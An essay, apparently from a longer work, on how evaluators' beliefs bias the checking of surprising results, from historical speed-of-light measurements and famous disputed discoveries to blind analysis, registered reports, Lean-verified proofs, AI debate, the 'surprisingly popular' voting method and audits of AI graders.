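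The scientists' first reaction to unexpected results still seems somewhat too suspicious. They followed up 154 of the 223 unexpected results, and 84 recurred. At least 38% of the total were therefore repeatable, but the scientists had at first questioned the theory for only 12%. Not all 84 were discoveries, because a faulty method can produce the same error twice. But the scientists eventually gave theoretical explanations for 51, or 23% of the total. Their early suspicion probably did little harm, because they checked most of the results they doubted.

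When a result was expected, however, the scientists usually went straight on to the next experiment, so a fault that happened to produce the predicted answer had a good chance of going unnoticed.

Fugelsang and colleagues then gave 32 people a simplified version of the problem. Each person saw a series of patients who had taken a red or a blue pill and were either happy or not, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness. The introduction described either a believable mechanism for the pill, such as raising serotonin in the brain, or an unbelievable one, stopping the growth of a bacterium with no direct link to mood. Ratings were 2.0 points higher with strong data than with weak data when the mechanism was believable, but only 1.3 points higher when it wasn't. After 40 patients, this gap was no longer statistically significant.

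Correct reasoning can produce this pattern, even though it looks like people giving less weight to evidence for an unlikely claim. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a probability of 50% to 83%, a gain of 33 points, but it raises a probability of 1% to only about 5%, a gain of 4. Ratings on a scale like this one should therefore move less for a claim that starts out improbable, until the evidence accumulates.

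Some scientists deliberately investigate results that don't fit their expectations. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe the historical evidence as mixed, but they cite Kulkarni and Simon's finding that several famous scientists made important discoveries by attending to whatever surprised them.

### Stopping when the number looks right

Measurements of physical constants can be used to check scientists' confidence against later, more accurate results. A physicist reports a value and an error, such as 10 ± 2, and the true value should be within one stated error about two-thirds of the time and within three almost always. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published 1986) compared old measurements with better later ones and found that physicists were overconfident. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the recommended value for the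 speed of light was off by more than its stated error. Robert Millikan's 1912 figure for the charge of the electron was off by three times its stated error. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed with each other reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then have differed from their average by about seven stated errors.

The speed of light is the clearest case. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) lists the values that physicists reported before and after the Second World War. The last column below compares them with the modern figure of 299,792.458 kilometres per second, which physicists have since fixed by definition.

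| Source | Value and stated error (km/s) | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 |
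| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 |

The first five values are all too low by more than their stated error. These low values led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing over time, according to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016).

Raymond Birge, who ran the physics department at Berkeley, spent decades working out the best values for the physical constants. In 1957 he looked back on eight early results that six investigators had obtained with four different methods. The results agreed with each other twice as well as they should have, given their stated errors. All eight also erred in the same direction, which would happen only once in 128 times if each result were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others.

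Birge's explanation was that a new apparatus always has faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the faults until the result comes close to that value, and then stops looking.

Suppose the last three digits of the true value are 792 and those of the accepted value are 776. An apparatus has one fault that adds 30 and another that subtracts 16, so it reads 806. The investigator knows that something is wrong, finds the first fault and corrects it. The apparatus now reads 776, which matches the accepted value, so the investigator stops looking and the second fault remains. If the investigator had found both faults, the apparatus would have read the true 792, and the search would have continued because that reading differs from the accepted value.

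This also counts a belief twice. The investigator stops making corrections when the result agrees with the accepted value, and other physicists then take that agreement as new evidence for the value. The investigator need not be dishonest, since every correction is a good one. Referees show the reverse pattern when they look more closely at disappointing results.

But early stopping can't explain everything. It would make laboratories agree too well, but Youden reports in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that two laboratories' values for the same constant almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. Overconfidence about hidden faults is probably more common. Millikan's error came from a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Part of the trouble with the 1935 measurement came from Birge, who supplied its stated error after setting aside the more scattered observations.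 If he had included them all, the stated error would have been about 13, and the modern value would have been only 1.4 times that error away.

Some of the first people to correct the official speed of light weren't trying to measure it. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and found that they got more accurate distances with a speed higher than the official one. Carl Aslakson, who used a similar American system for surveying, noticed that its distances didn't match those measured on the ground. Like Dunbar's biologists, he first checked the equipment and the calculations. As a last resort, he worked out what speed would make the distances agree, and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair's independent analysis at the Army Map Service had implied 299,792.3 km/s. Physicists now often hide a result from themselves until they have finished looking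 for errors, so that they don't stop looking once it matches what they expect.

### Two surprises that held up and two that didn't

Popular histories of science often describe discoverers whom nobody believed. The table below compares two of the best-known cases with two claims that scientists were right to doubt. The last row gives the time from the first published report to general agreement.

| | Quasicrystals | Stomach bacteria | Faster-than-light neutrinos | Polywater |
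|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why it seemed unlikely | Repeating patterns can't have fivefold symmetry | Doctors thought the stomach too acid for bacteria and blamed ulcers on acid and stress | It contradicted relativity | Chemists had studied water for centuries without finding a second, denser liquid form |
| Evidence offered | Electron diffraction patterns from a metal alloy | Bacteria in patients with gastritis and ulcers | Particles arrived about 60 billionths of a second early | Odd properties of liquid from very thin glass tubes |
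| Main objection | Ordinary crystals had grown together | The bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged | An undiscovered timing fault | Dissolved impurities |
| What settled it | Larger specimens, which others could study with X-rays | Trials in which killing the bacteria stopped ulcers returning | A loose cable, and measurements by other detectors | Chemical analysis |
| Time | About 3 years | About 11 years | About 9 months | About 11 years |

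Dan Shechtman saw the first quasicrystal in April 1982, while visiting a US government laboratory. He later left his research group, and a journal rejected his first paper in 1984. Another journal published a shorter version that November, about five weeks after receiving it, and physicists who had been working on a theory of such structures published their theory the following month. Most of the delay came before the paper was published. In the usual story, a superior handed Shechtman a textbook and later asked him to leave the group, and the scientific world ridiculed him for years. The long resistance came above all from Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes, who kept proposing new arrangements of ordinary crystals until his death in 1994. By then, Lakatos would have called his position a theory in decline. Shechtman won a Nobel prize in 2011.

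Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, in Perth, reported spiral bacteria in inflamed stomachs in 1983. Marshall later swallowed a culture of them to show that they caused disease. A meeting of Australian gastroenterologists turned down the pair's summary in 1983, but *The Lancet* published their letters that year and a full paper in 1984, and other laboratories soon found the same bacteria. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that doctors accepted the idea that bacteria cause ulcers about as fast as the evidence came in, contrary to the popular story that a complacent profession ignored it for a decade.

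That evidence took time to collect. The 1984 paper covered 100 patients, only 13 of whom had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. All 13 carried the bacteria, but so do many people who never get an ulcer. Drinking the bacteria inflamed Marshall's stomach but did not give him an ulcer. In a trial he and his colleagues published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had lost them. An American government panel recommended antibiotics in 1994. Some doctors were surely too slow to accept the evidence, but those who withheld judgement in 1984 had good reason.

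In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the ground from Geneva to a detector in Italy had travelled faster than light. Newspapers asked whether Einstein was wrong, but the physicists offered no theory and asked others to find a mistake. They calculated that chance and known errors would produce such a result less than once in a billion times. That figure isn't the likelihood ratio for faster-than-light travel, because it leaves out unknown errors. If even one such experiment in 100 has an unknown timing fault of that size, the ratio can't exceed 100, however many neutrinos the detector counts. There was also strong evidence against the result. Neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away reached Earth in 1987 within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years earlier.

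The polywater episode began in 1962 with a Soviet report of a thick liquid that condensed in fine tubes and would not freeze or boil at the usual temperatures. Western laboratories began studying it in the late 1960s. Sceptics objected that if it were more stable than ordinary water, the oceans should have turned into it long ago. Chemists then found sodium, silica and traces consistent with sweat in their samples, and its main proponent, Boris Deryagin, withdrew the claim in 1973. Many chemists had believed in polywater for a while, so this was as much a case of false acceptance as of justified doubt.

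In all four cases, sceptics first objected that an ordinary fault or contamination had produced the result, and they were right in two. Nobody could have sorted the true claims from the false ones by how surprising they were. The neutrino claim was the most surprising and was false, but polywater, which broke no fundamental law, was false too. Surprise also did not determine how long the arguments lasted. The neutrino result challenged far more of physics than the bacteria did of medicine, yet physicists settled it more than ten times as fast, because checking a cable takes less time than waiting to see whether ulcers return.

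A false claim can also be unsurprising. In 1903, soon after the discovery of X-rays and radioactivity, the French physicist René Blondlot announced another kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of scientists reported seeing its effects. In the popular version, the American Robert Wood ended the affair in 1904 by secretly removing an essential prism from Blondlot's apparatus, while Blondlot kept reading off results. The historian Mary Jo Nye showed in 1980 that physicists outside France had already been failing to find the rays. A plausibility check would have missed the error, which people exposed by looking for the rays and seeing nothing.

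### What lists of rejected discoveries leave out

In *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber collected many cases of scientists rejecting good work. He blamed established theories, religious belief, rivalry between schools, and deference to rank. In one story, the physicist Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper he had written. A scientific society rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who the author was. The Spanish physicist Juan Miguel Campanario has built larger collections. One from 2009 describes 24 future Nobel laureates who met resistance from editors or referees over the work that later won them the prize.

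These collections prove that referees sometimes reject correct work, even work of the highest quality. They can't show how often this happens, because their compilers chose cases knowing how each one ended. Suppose referees reject 20 surprising claims that turn out to be right. Half of their rejections were mistakes if they also rejected 20 wrong claims, but only about one in a thousand was if they also rejected 20,000. A historian who collects the mistaken rejections ends up with the same 20 stories in either case.

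Calculating the other rate, the share of correct surprising claims that evaluators reject, also requires knowing how many correct surprising claims they accept. The same 20 rejections would be about 1% of the total if colleagues had accepted 2,000 of these claims, but 80% if they had accepted only five. The collections leave out these cases too, because uneventful acceptance makes a dull story. Some rejected claims may also be correct but never vindicated, which would make the true number of false rejections higher than any list shows.

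In 1996, Campanario came closer to measuring how often scientists meet resistance by examining 205 commentaries by scientists on their own papers, which were among the most cited ever published. In 22 of the commentaries (11%), the scientist mentioned difficulty or resistance in doing the work or getting it published. This suggests that most influential papers met less resistance than the famous stories imply. But some scientists may not have mentioned a rejection, papers that were never published couldn't be in the sample, and heavily cited papers need not be surprising.

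Examples of the opposite error are just as easy to collect. In 1953 the chemist Irving Langmuir gave a talk on what he called pathological science, describing N-rays and several other supposed discoveries that had fooled the scientists who reported them. Readers could conclude from Barber's examples that scientists are too strict, or from Langmuir's that they are too gullible, and comparing the two lists would not settle which conclusion is right.

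Researchers would need to choose the claims before knowing the outcome, as the replication projects in psychology did. For example, they could take every manuscript a journal received in one year, mark those whose results the referees called hard to believe, and check decades later which results had held up. Siler and colleagues followed medical manuscripts in this way, but they counted citations rather than checking whether the findings were true.

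## Checks that do not depend on the evaluator's beliefs

The physicists in Birge's account stopped looking for faults once their reading matched the accepted value. They could do this only because they could see the reading. Researchers have since found several ways to keep beliefs about an answer from affecting how it is checked. They can hide the answer, or have a program check every step towards it. Where people or AI judges still have to decide, researchers can give them better arguments, combine their votes differently, or measure how much their beliefs mislead them.

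### Hiding the result from the analysts

In a blind analysis, a computer changes the data or the result by an amount that the analysts don't know. The analysts look for and correct errors until they agree that they have finished. The computer then undoes the change, and they report whatever number appears. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) describe how particle physicists and cosmologists do this, and urge biologists and psychologists to do the same.

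The apparatus should measure the speed of light as 792, but two faults make it read 806. The accepted value is 776. If the software adds a hidden offset of 40, the screen shows 846, and correcting the first fault brings it down to 816. The investigator who saw readings without the offset stopped at this point, because the reading was 776. A blind investigator, who doesn't know the offset, has no reason to stop at 816. Correcting the second fault gives 832, and subtracting the offset leaves 792. A blind investigator may still run out of time before finding every fault, but is no longer more likely to stop at the accepted value.

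The change has to hide the result the analyst is looking for. Adding 40 to every patient's score wouldn't hide whether a drug worked, because the difference between the groups would be the same. An analyst comparing groups can instead work with shuffled group labels, and see that one group did better without knowing which group took the drug.

Blinding takes little money, but somebody has to plan it and keep the secret. It also removes a useful warning, since an analyst who can't see the answer can't notice that it is absurd. And it doesn't reveal faults that nobody looks for. OPERA's physicists analysed their neutrino timings blind, using timing corrections they knew to be out of date until the analysis was complete, but a loose cable still made the neutrinos appear faster than light. Blinding the analysis also doesn't stop referees from judging a paper by its result, which they see when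 they read it.

### Accepting a paper before it has results

In a registered report, referees judge a study before its results exist. The authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If the referees approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After the authors collect the data, the referees check only that they followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the results. Like Mahoney's referees who read a manuscript without results, these referees can't let dislike of the outcome affect their judgment of the methods.

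*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many registered reports are replications, but the figure was still only about half for those that tested something new.

The 96% can't be the rate at which psychologists' hypotheses succeed. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 80% of such studies would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. Many negative results must therefore go unpublished or be turned into positive ones before publication. Referees aren't responsible for all of this, because authors may leave a disappointing study unpublished or try other analyses until one gives a positive result. Authors may also choose registered reports for their riskier ideas.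 The gap of 52 points may reflect the combined effect of all these causes.

A newer comparison suggests that the journal's promise to publish matters more than the plan. In the usual form of preregistration, researchers publicly record their plans, but the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. Their authors may have departed from their plans, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a recorded plan alone evidently doesn't bring the share close to that of registered reports.

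Registered reports don't seem to be duller than ordinary papers, either. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate registered reports and comparable ordinary ones. The researchers rated the registered reports clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

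The main drawback of registering a study in advance is delay, because researchers have to wait for the referees before they can start. Referees can also still reject a question because they find the hypothesis far-fetched, so registration moves the plausibility check to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. Accidental discoveries can't be registered in advance. Shechtman was not looking for fivefold symmetry when he saw it, though another laboratory could have registered an attempt to repeat the observation.

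### Checking every step by machine

In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a formal language. It tests each step against fixed rules of logic, which are the same whether or not anyone believes the theorem. Lean is the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

In October 2026, proofs checked in Lean overturned an assumption that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With n switches, there are 2^n settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm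 for 3-SAT needs time of at least

2^(cn)

Most specialists believed the hypothesis. William Gasarch, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Lance Fortnow, shared that belief and had called the hypothesis "widely believed" in a draft two years earlier. He gave two reasons, that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm and that it was his opinion. He published the draft after the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. Fortnow was a little more guarded about the stronger version. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he wrote that nobody could be completely confident in it, but that computer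 scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations. Fortnow explains OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the algorithm takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O stands for some fixed constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the number multiplying n would be 1 for 2^16 switches, 0.5 for 2^256 and 0.31 for 2^1024. It falls towards zero, so it eventually drops below any c that anyone might name, and the hypothesis is false.

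Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens.

Only the proof could persuade a sceptic, because nobody could have tested the claim by running the program. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store.

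Lean settled whether the theorem in each file follows from that file's definitions, but people still had to check that it was the theorem they meant to state. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the system, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the easy version. Files can also prove less than readers assume. In OpenAI's earlier October release, 290 results came with Lean code, and the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem.

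OpenAI's Lean proof of the refutation has (log log n)² in place of log log n, which makes the algorithm slightly slower. The number multiplying n still falls to zero, so this weaker theorem also refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, but these were copies of the models that wrote the proof, so they could share a misreading. According to Novaknown, both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent checker, reported in early November that he had closed that gap for both.

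Reading a statement takes much less work than judging a long proof of something one disbelieves, and the disbelief has less chance to distort the judgment. Five days before the announcements, Fortnow wrote in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise. Two days after them, he wrote that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast", though he had not verified the proof himself. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also posted simpler proofs that people could follow. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation.

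Referees had recently made the opposite mistake with the same puzzle. A journal published a supposed proof that solving SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, takes nearly as long as trying every setting. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. They wanted the paper withdrawn, and its authors wrote a reply, which Computational Complexity (2025) linked to. Most specialists would have found the conclusion plausible, which may be why the referees were not more careful, though nobody has shown this. Lean would have rejected the proof until somebody proved the assumption or listed it as an extra axiom.

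Formal proof used to take a great deal of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run that took an AI about eleven days and produced 13 million lines. The Xena post's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to check them.

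Reading the formal statements may now be the bottleneck. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside the standard library. Lean's proof checker has also had a bug.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true for anyone who hasn't studied the proof. But Lean's authority doesn't depend on beliefs about the result, whereas a referee's is weakest when the result contradicts what the referee believes.

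Formal proof works only for mathematics and software, where people can define every term exactly. Researchers cannot use it to establish, for example, that an allergy drug slows cancer.

### Hearing both sides

In an AI debate, two language models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The judge must still weigh the arguments, but no longer has to think of the best one against their own view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested whether this helps people who start with strong beliefs.

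In one study, judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 or climate change assessed factual claims about the subject. Some heard a debate between two AI advisers, while others talked to a single adviser. Those who heard a debate were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, depending on the subject, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most from debate, improving by as much as 15.2 points on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, who were the most likely to find the correct answers surprising, gained the least, improving by 4.7 points.

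This doesn't show that the sceptics listened unfairly, because the same evidence should leave someone who starts out doubtful less convinced than someone who starts out undecided.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. Models told to play a person with particular beliefs and background were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for models without such a role. This result looks promising for AI judges, but the answer key was the scientific consensus, which the models' training data covered. The experiment therefore couldn't test how AI judges handle true claims that contradict what they learned in training as well as what human judges believe.

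Debate seems to work best when the judge can verify part of what the debaters claim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were real. Compared with no debate, this raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. But few people have strong beliefs about a story they haven't read, so these results may not apply to questions on which judges do have strong beliefs.

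Debaters' own beliefs can also affect how persuasive they are. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side of a question each model favoured, then had the models debate before a judge whose described views conflicted with theirs. When the models could choose a side, they tended to defend the judge's. They were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had an advantage.

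These were matters of opinion, so no correct answer could have lost. If the same holds for questions of fact, a surprising but true answer could lose a debate because both debaters disbelieve it and whichever model has to defend it argues badly. Developers can remove the advantage of speaking second by having both sides write at the same time, but it is harder to find a debater that believes the surprising answer.

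### Comparing votes with predicted votes

A majority vote can't recover a correct answer that most voters reject, whether the voters are people, several AI judges, or repeated samples from one model. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that sometimes can. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which the paper calls the "surprisingly popular" answer.

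The method works because people who know a surprising truth often know that others don't. Someone who has seen on a map that Reno is west of San Diego expects most people to say it is east, while those who say east expect almost everyone to agree with them.

Suppose 30% of people would say "west" if Reno is west of San Diego, and 2% would say it if Reno isn't. Also assume that everyone knows these two percentages, starts with a 20% prior for "west", and then updates on their own impression of the map. Bayes' rule gives the following figures.

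| | People who say "west" | People who say "east" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence in their own answer | 79% | 85% |
| Predicted share saying "west" | 24% | 6% |

The majority wrongly answers "east". Giving more weight to confident people makes things worse, since those who say "east" are also more confident. But the method picks "west", because 30% of people give that answer, while the average prediction is that only 12% will.

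"West" gets 30% of the vote if it is right and 2% if it is wrong. Nobody is certain which is the case, so everyone predicts a figure between the two, and the average prediction also falls between them. Whatever the exact numbers, the correct answer must therefore get more votes than predicted, as long as people are more likely to choose an answer when it is true and have a realistic idea of how others would vote in each case.

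Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and on the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and requires asking each person only one more question.

The method fails if people misjudge how others will answer. Suppose those who say "west" predict that 60% of the group will agree with them, and the others predict that 20% will say "west". The average prediction is then 32%, just above the actual 30%, and the method wrongly picks "east". A false belief can also be surprisingly popular. If 10% of people believe a false rumour and everyone expects the figure to be 5%, the method counts the rumour as true.

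It also fails when nobody knows the truth, because there is no informed minority to find. This could be a serious problem for AI judges. When one judge in Yue and Vance's experiments rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too, so a developer would first have to find out whether some judges know the answers that the rest reject.

Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, worry that asking journal referees to guess whether their colleagues will like a paper could discourage debate and encourage everyone to think alike, even though it might make referees agree more often. Prelec's method uses the guesses only as a baseline, but a referee who has just predicted that everyone else will reject a paper may still find it harder to recommend it.

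### Testing the grader

Before trusting a grader, a developer can also measure how it treats surprising truths, meaning correct answers that contradict what the grader believes. The developer collects questions with known answers from several subjects and asks the grader each question in a separate session to record what it believes. The grader then judges correct and wrong answers without seeing the key. The developer reports the share of correct answers the grader rejected for each kind of question, without averaging the shares into one score.

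Good test questions have answers that were established without relying on anyone's sense of what is plausible. Examples include machine-checked theorems that contradict an old conjecture, findings that replications confirmed although prediction-market traders doubted them, and events that happened after a model's training ended. Three widely believed assumptions were refuted in October 2026 alone, since Anthropic also found slightly faster algorithms for two problems that Gasarch had expected to have none. A model trained before then is likely to rate all three refutations as implausible.

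The test also needs surprising answers that are false. A grader that accepts everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

A test needs enough examples of each rare kind of question. If a grader rejects none of 50 correct answers about former states, its true rate of false rejection could still be about 6%. If it rejects 10 of the 50, the true rate could be from about 10% to 34%. Collecting and checking several dozen surprising truths in every subject takes the most work, which is why a single accuracy figure is so much more common.

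The developer also has to give the grader evidence of known strength and measure how much its belief changes, because a high rate of false rejection doesn't by itself show that the grader applies an extra penalty.

For example, the developer could tell the grader that a test supports the answer, and that the test is right 95% of the time whether the answer is correct or incorrect. Like the report on the cancer drug, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 19, so a grader that gave the answer a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 68%. If it gives only 40%, its odds have risen from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6 instead of 19. If the factor is close to 19 for answers the grader expected and much lower for those it doubted, the grader is penalising answers for being surprising.

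Instructions don't reliably fix the problem, as GPT-4o's trouble with false references showed, so measuring it matters. An audit at least shows the developer which subjects need a reference answer or a human expert.

An audit goes out of date, though. Once its questions are public, later models may learn the answers in training, and it no longer tests how they grade correct answers that surprise them. An audit also covers only surprising answers that someone has already confirmed, so a grader could pass it and still reject a new one that is correct.

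### Where none of these checks settles the question

All of these methods need a standard that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a hidden number, a formal rule or an eventual answer. Philosophy has very few such standards. For example, no experiment will soon show whether a person survives being copied, so there is no result to hide and no answer key for an audit.

Philosophers can use software to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe doing this for the logician Kurt Gödel's argument that God exists. The software found that the axioms in Gödel's manuscript contradict one another. It also confirmed that the conclusion follows from a version revised by the logician Dana Scott. This hasn't persuaded many atheists, because they can reject one of Scott's axioms. The remaining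 disagreement is about the premises, which people judge largely by how plausible they find them or their consequences.

The other methods are not much more useful for philosophical questions. Philosophers already hear both sides of a debate, but nobody can count how often this leads them to the right answer. The surprisingly popular answer would be meaningful only if people were more likely to hold a view when it is true, which is part of what philosophers dispute. Researchers can still test for bias by giving different readers the same style of argument for opposite conclusions, as Mahoney did with the puzzle experiment. This could show that readers penalise arguments for conclusions they dislike, but not which conclusion is correct.

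Long-range forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but too late to guide the evaluator. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997, some about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. An evaluator in 1997 would have had to wait until 2022 to learn whether to trust specialists' 25-year forecasts about borders.

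Evaluators can test forecasters on shorter-term questions in the meantime. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowd predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) applied Prelec's method to football, basketball and the 2018 American midterm elections, and found that it did slightly better than other ways of combining forecasts when the forecasters were proven experts. But accuracy about next week's games is weak evidence of accuracy about the next 25 years. An evaluator who reads a surprising forecast for 2050 can check its arithmetic and sources, but must judge most of the rest by whether it seems plausible.
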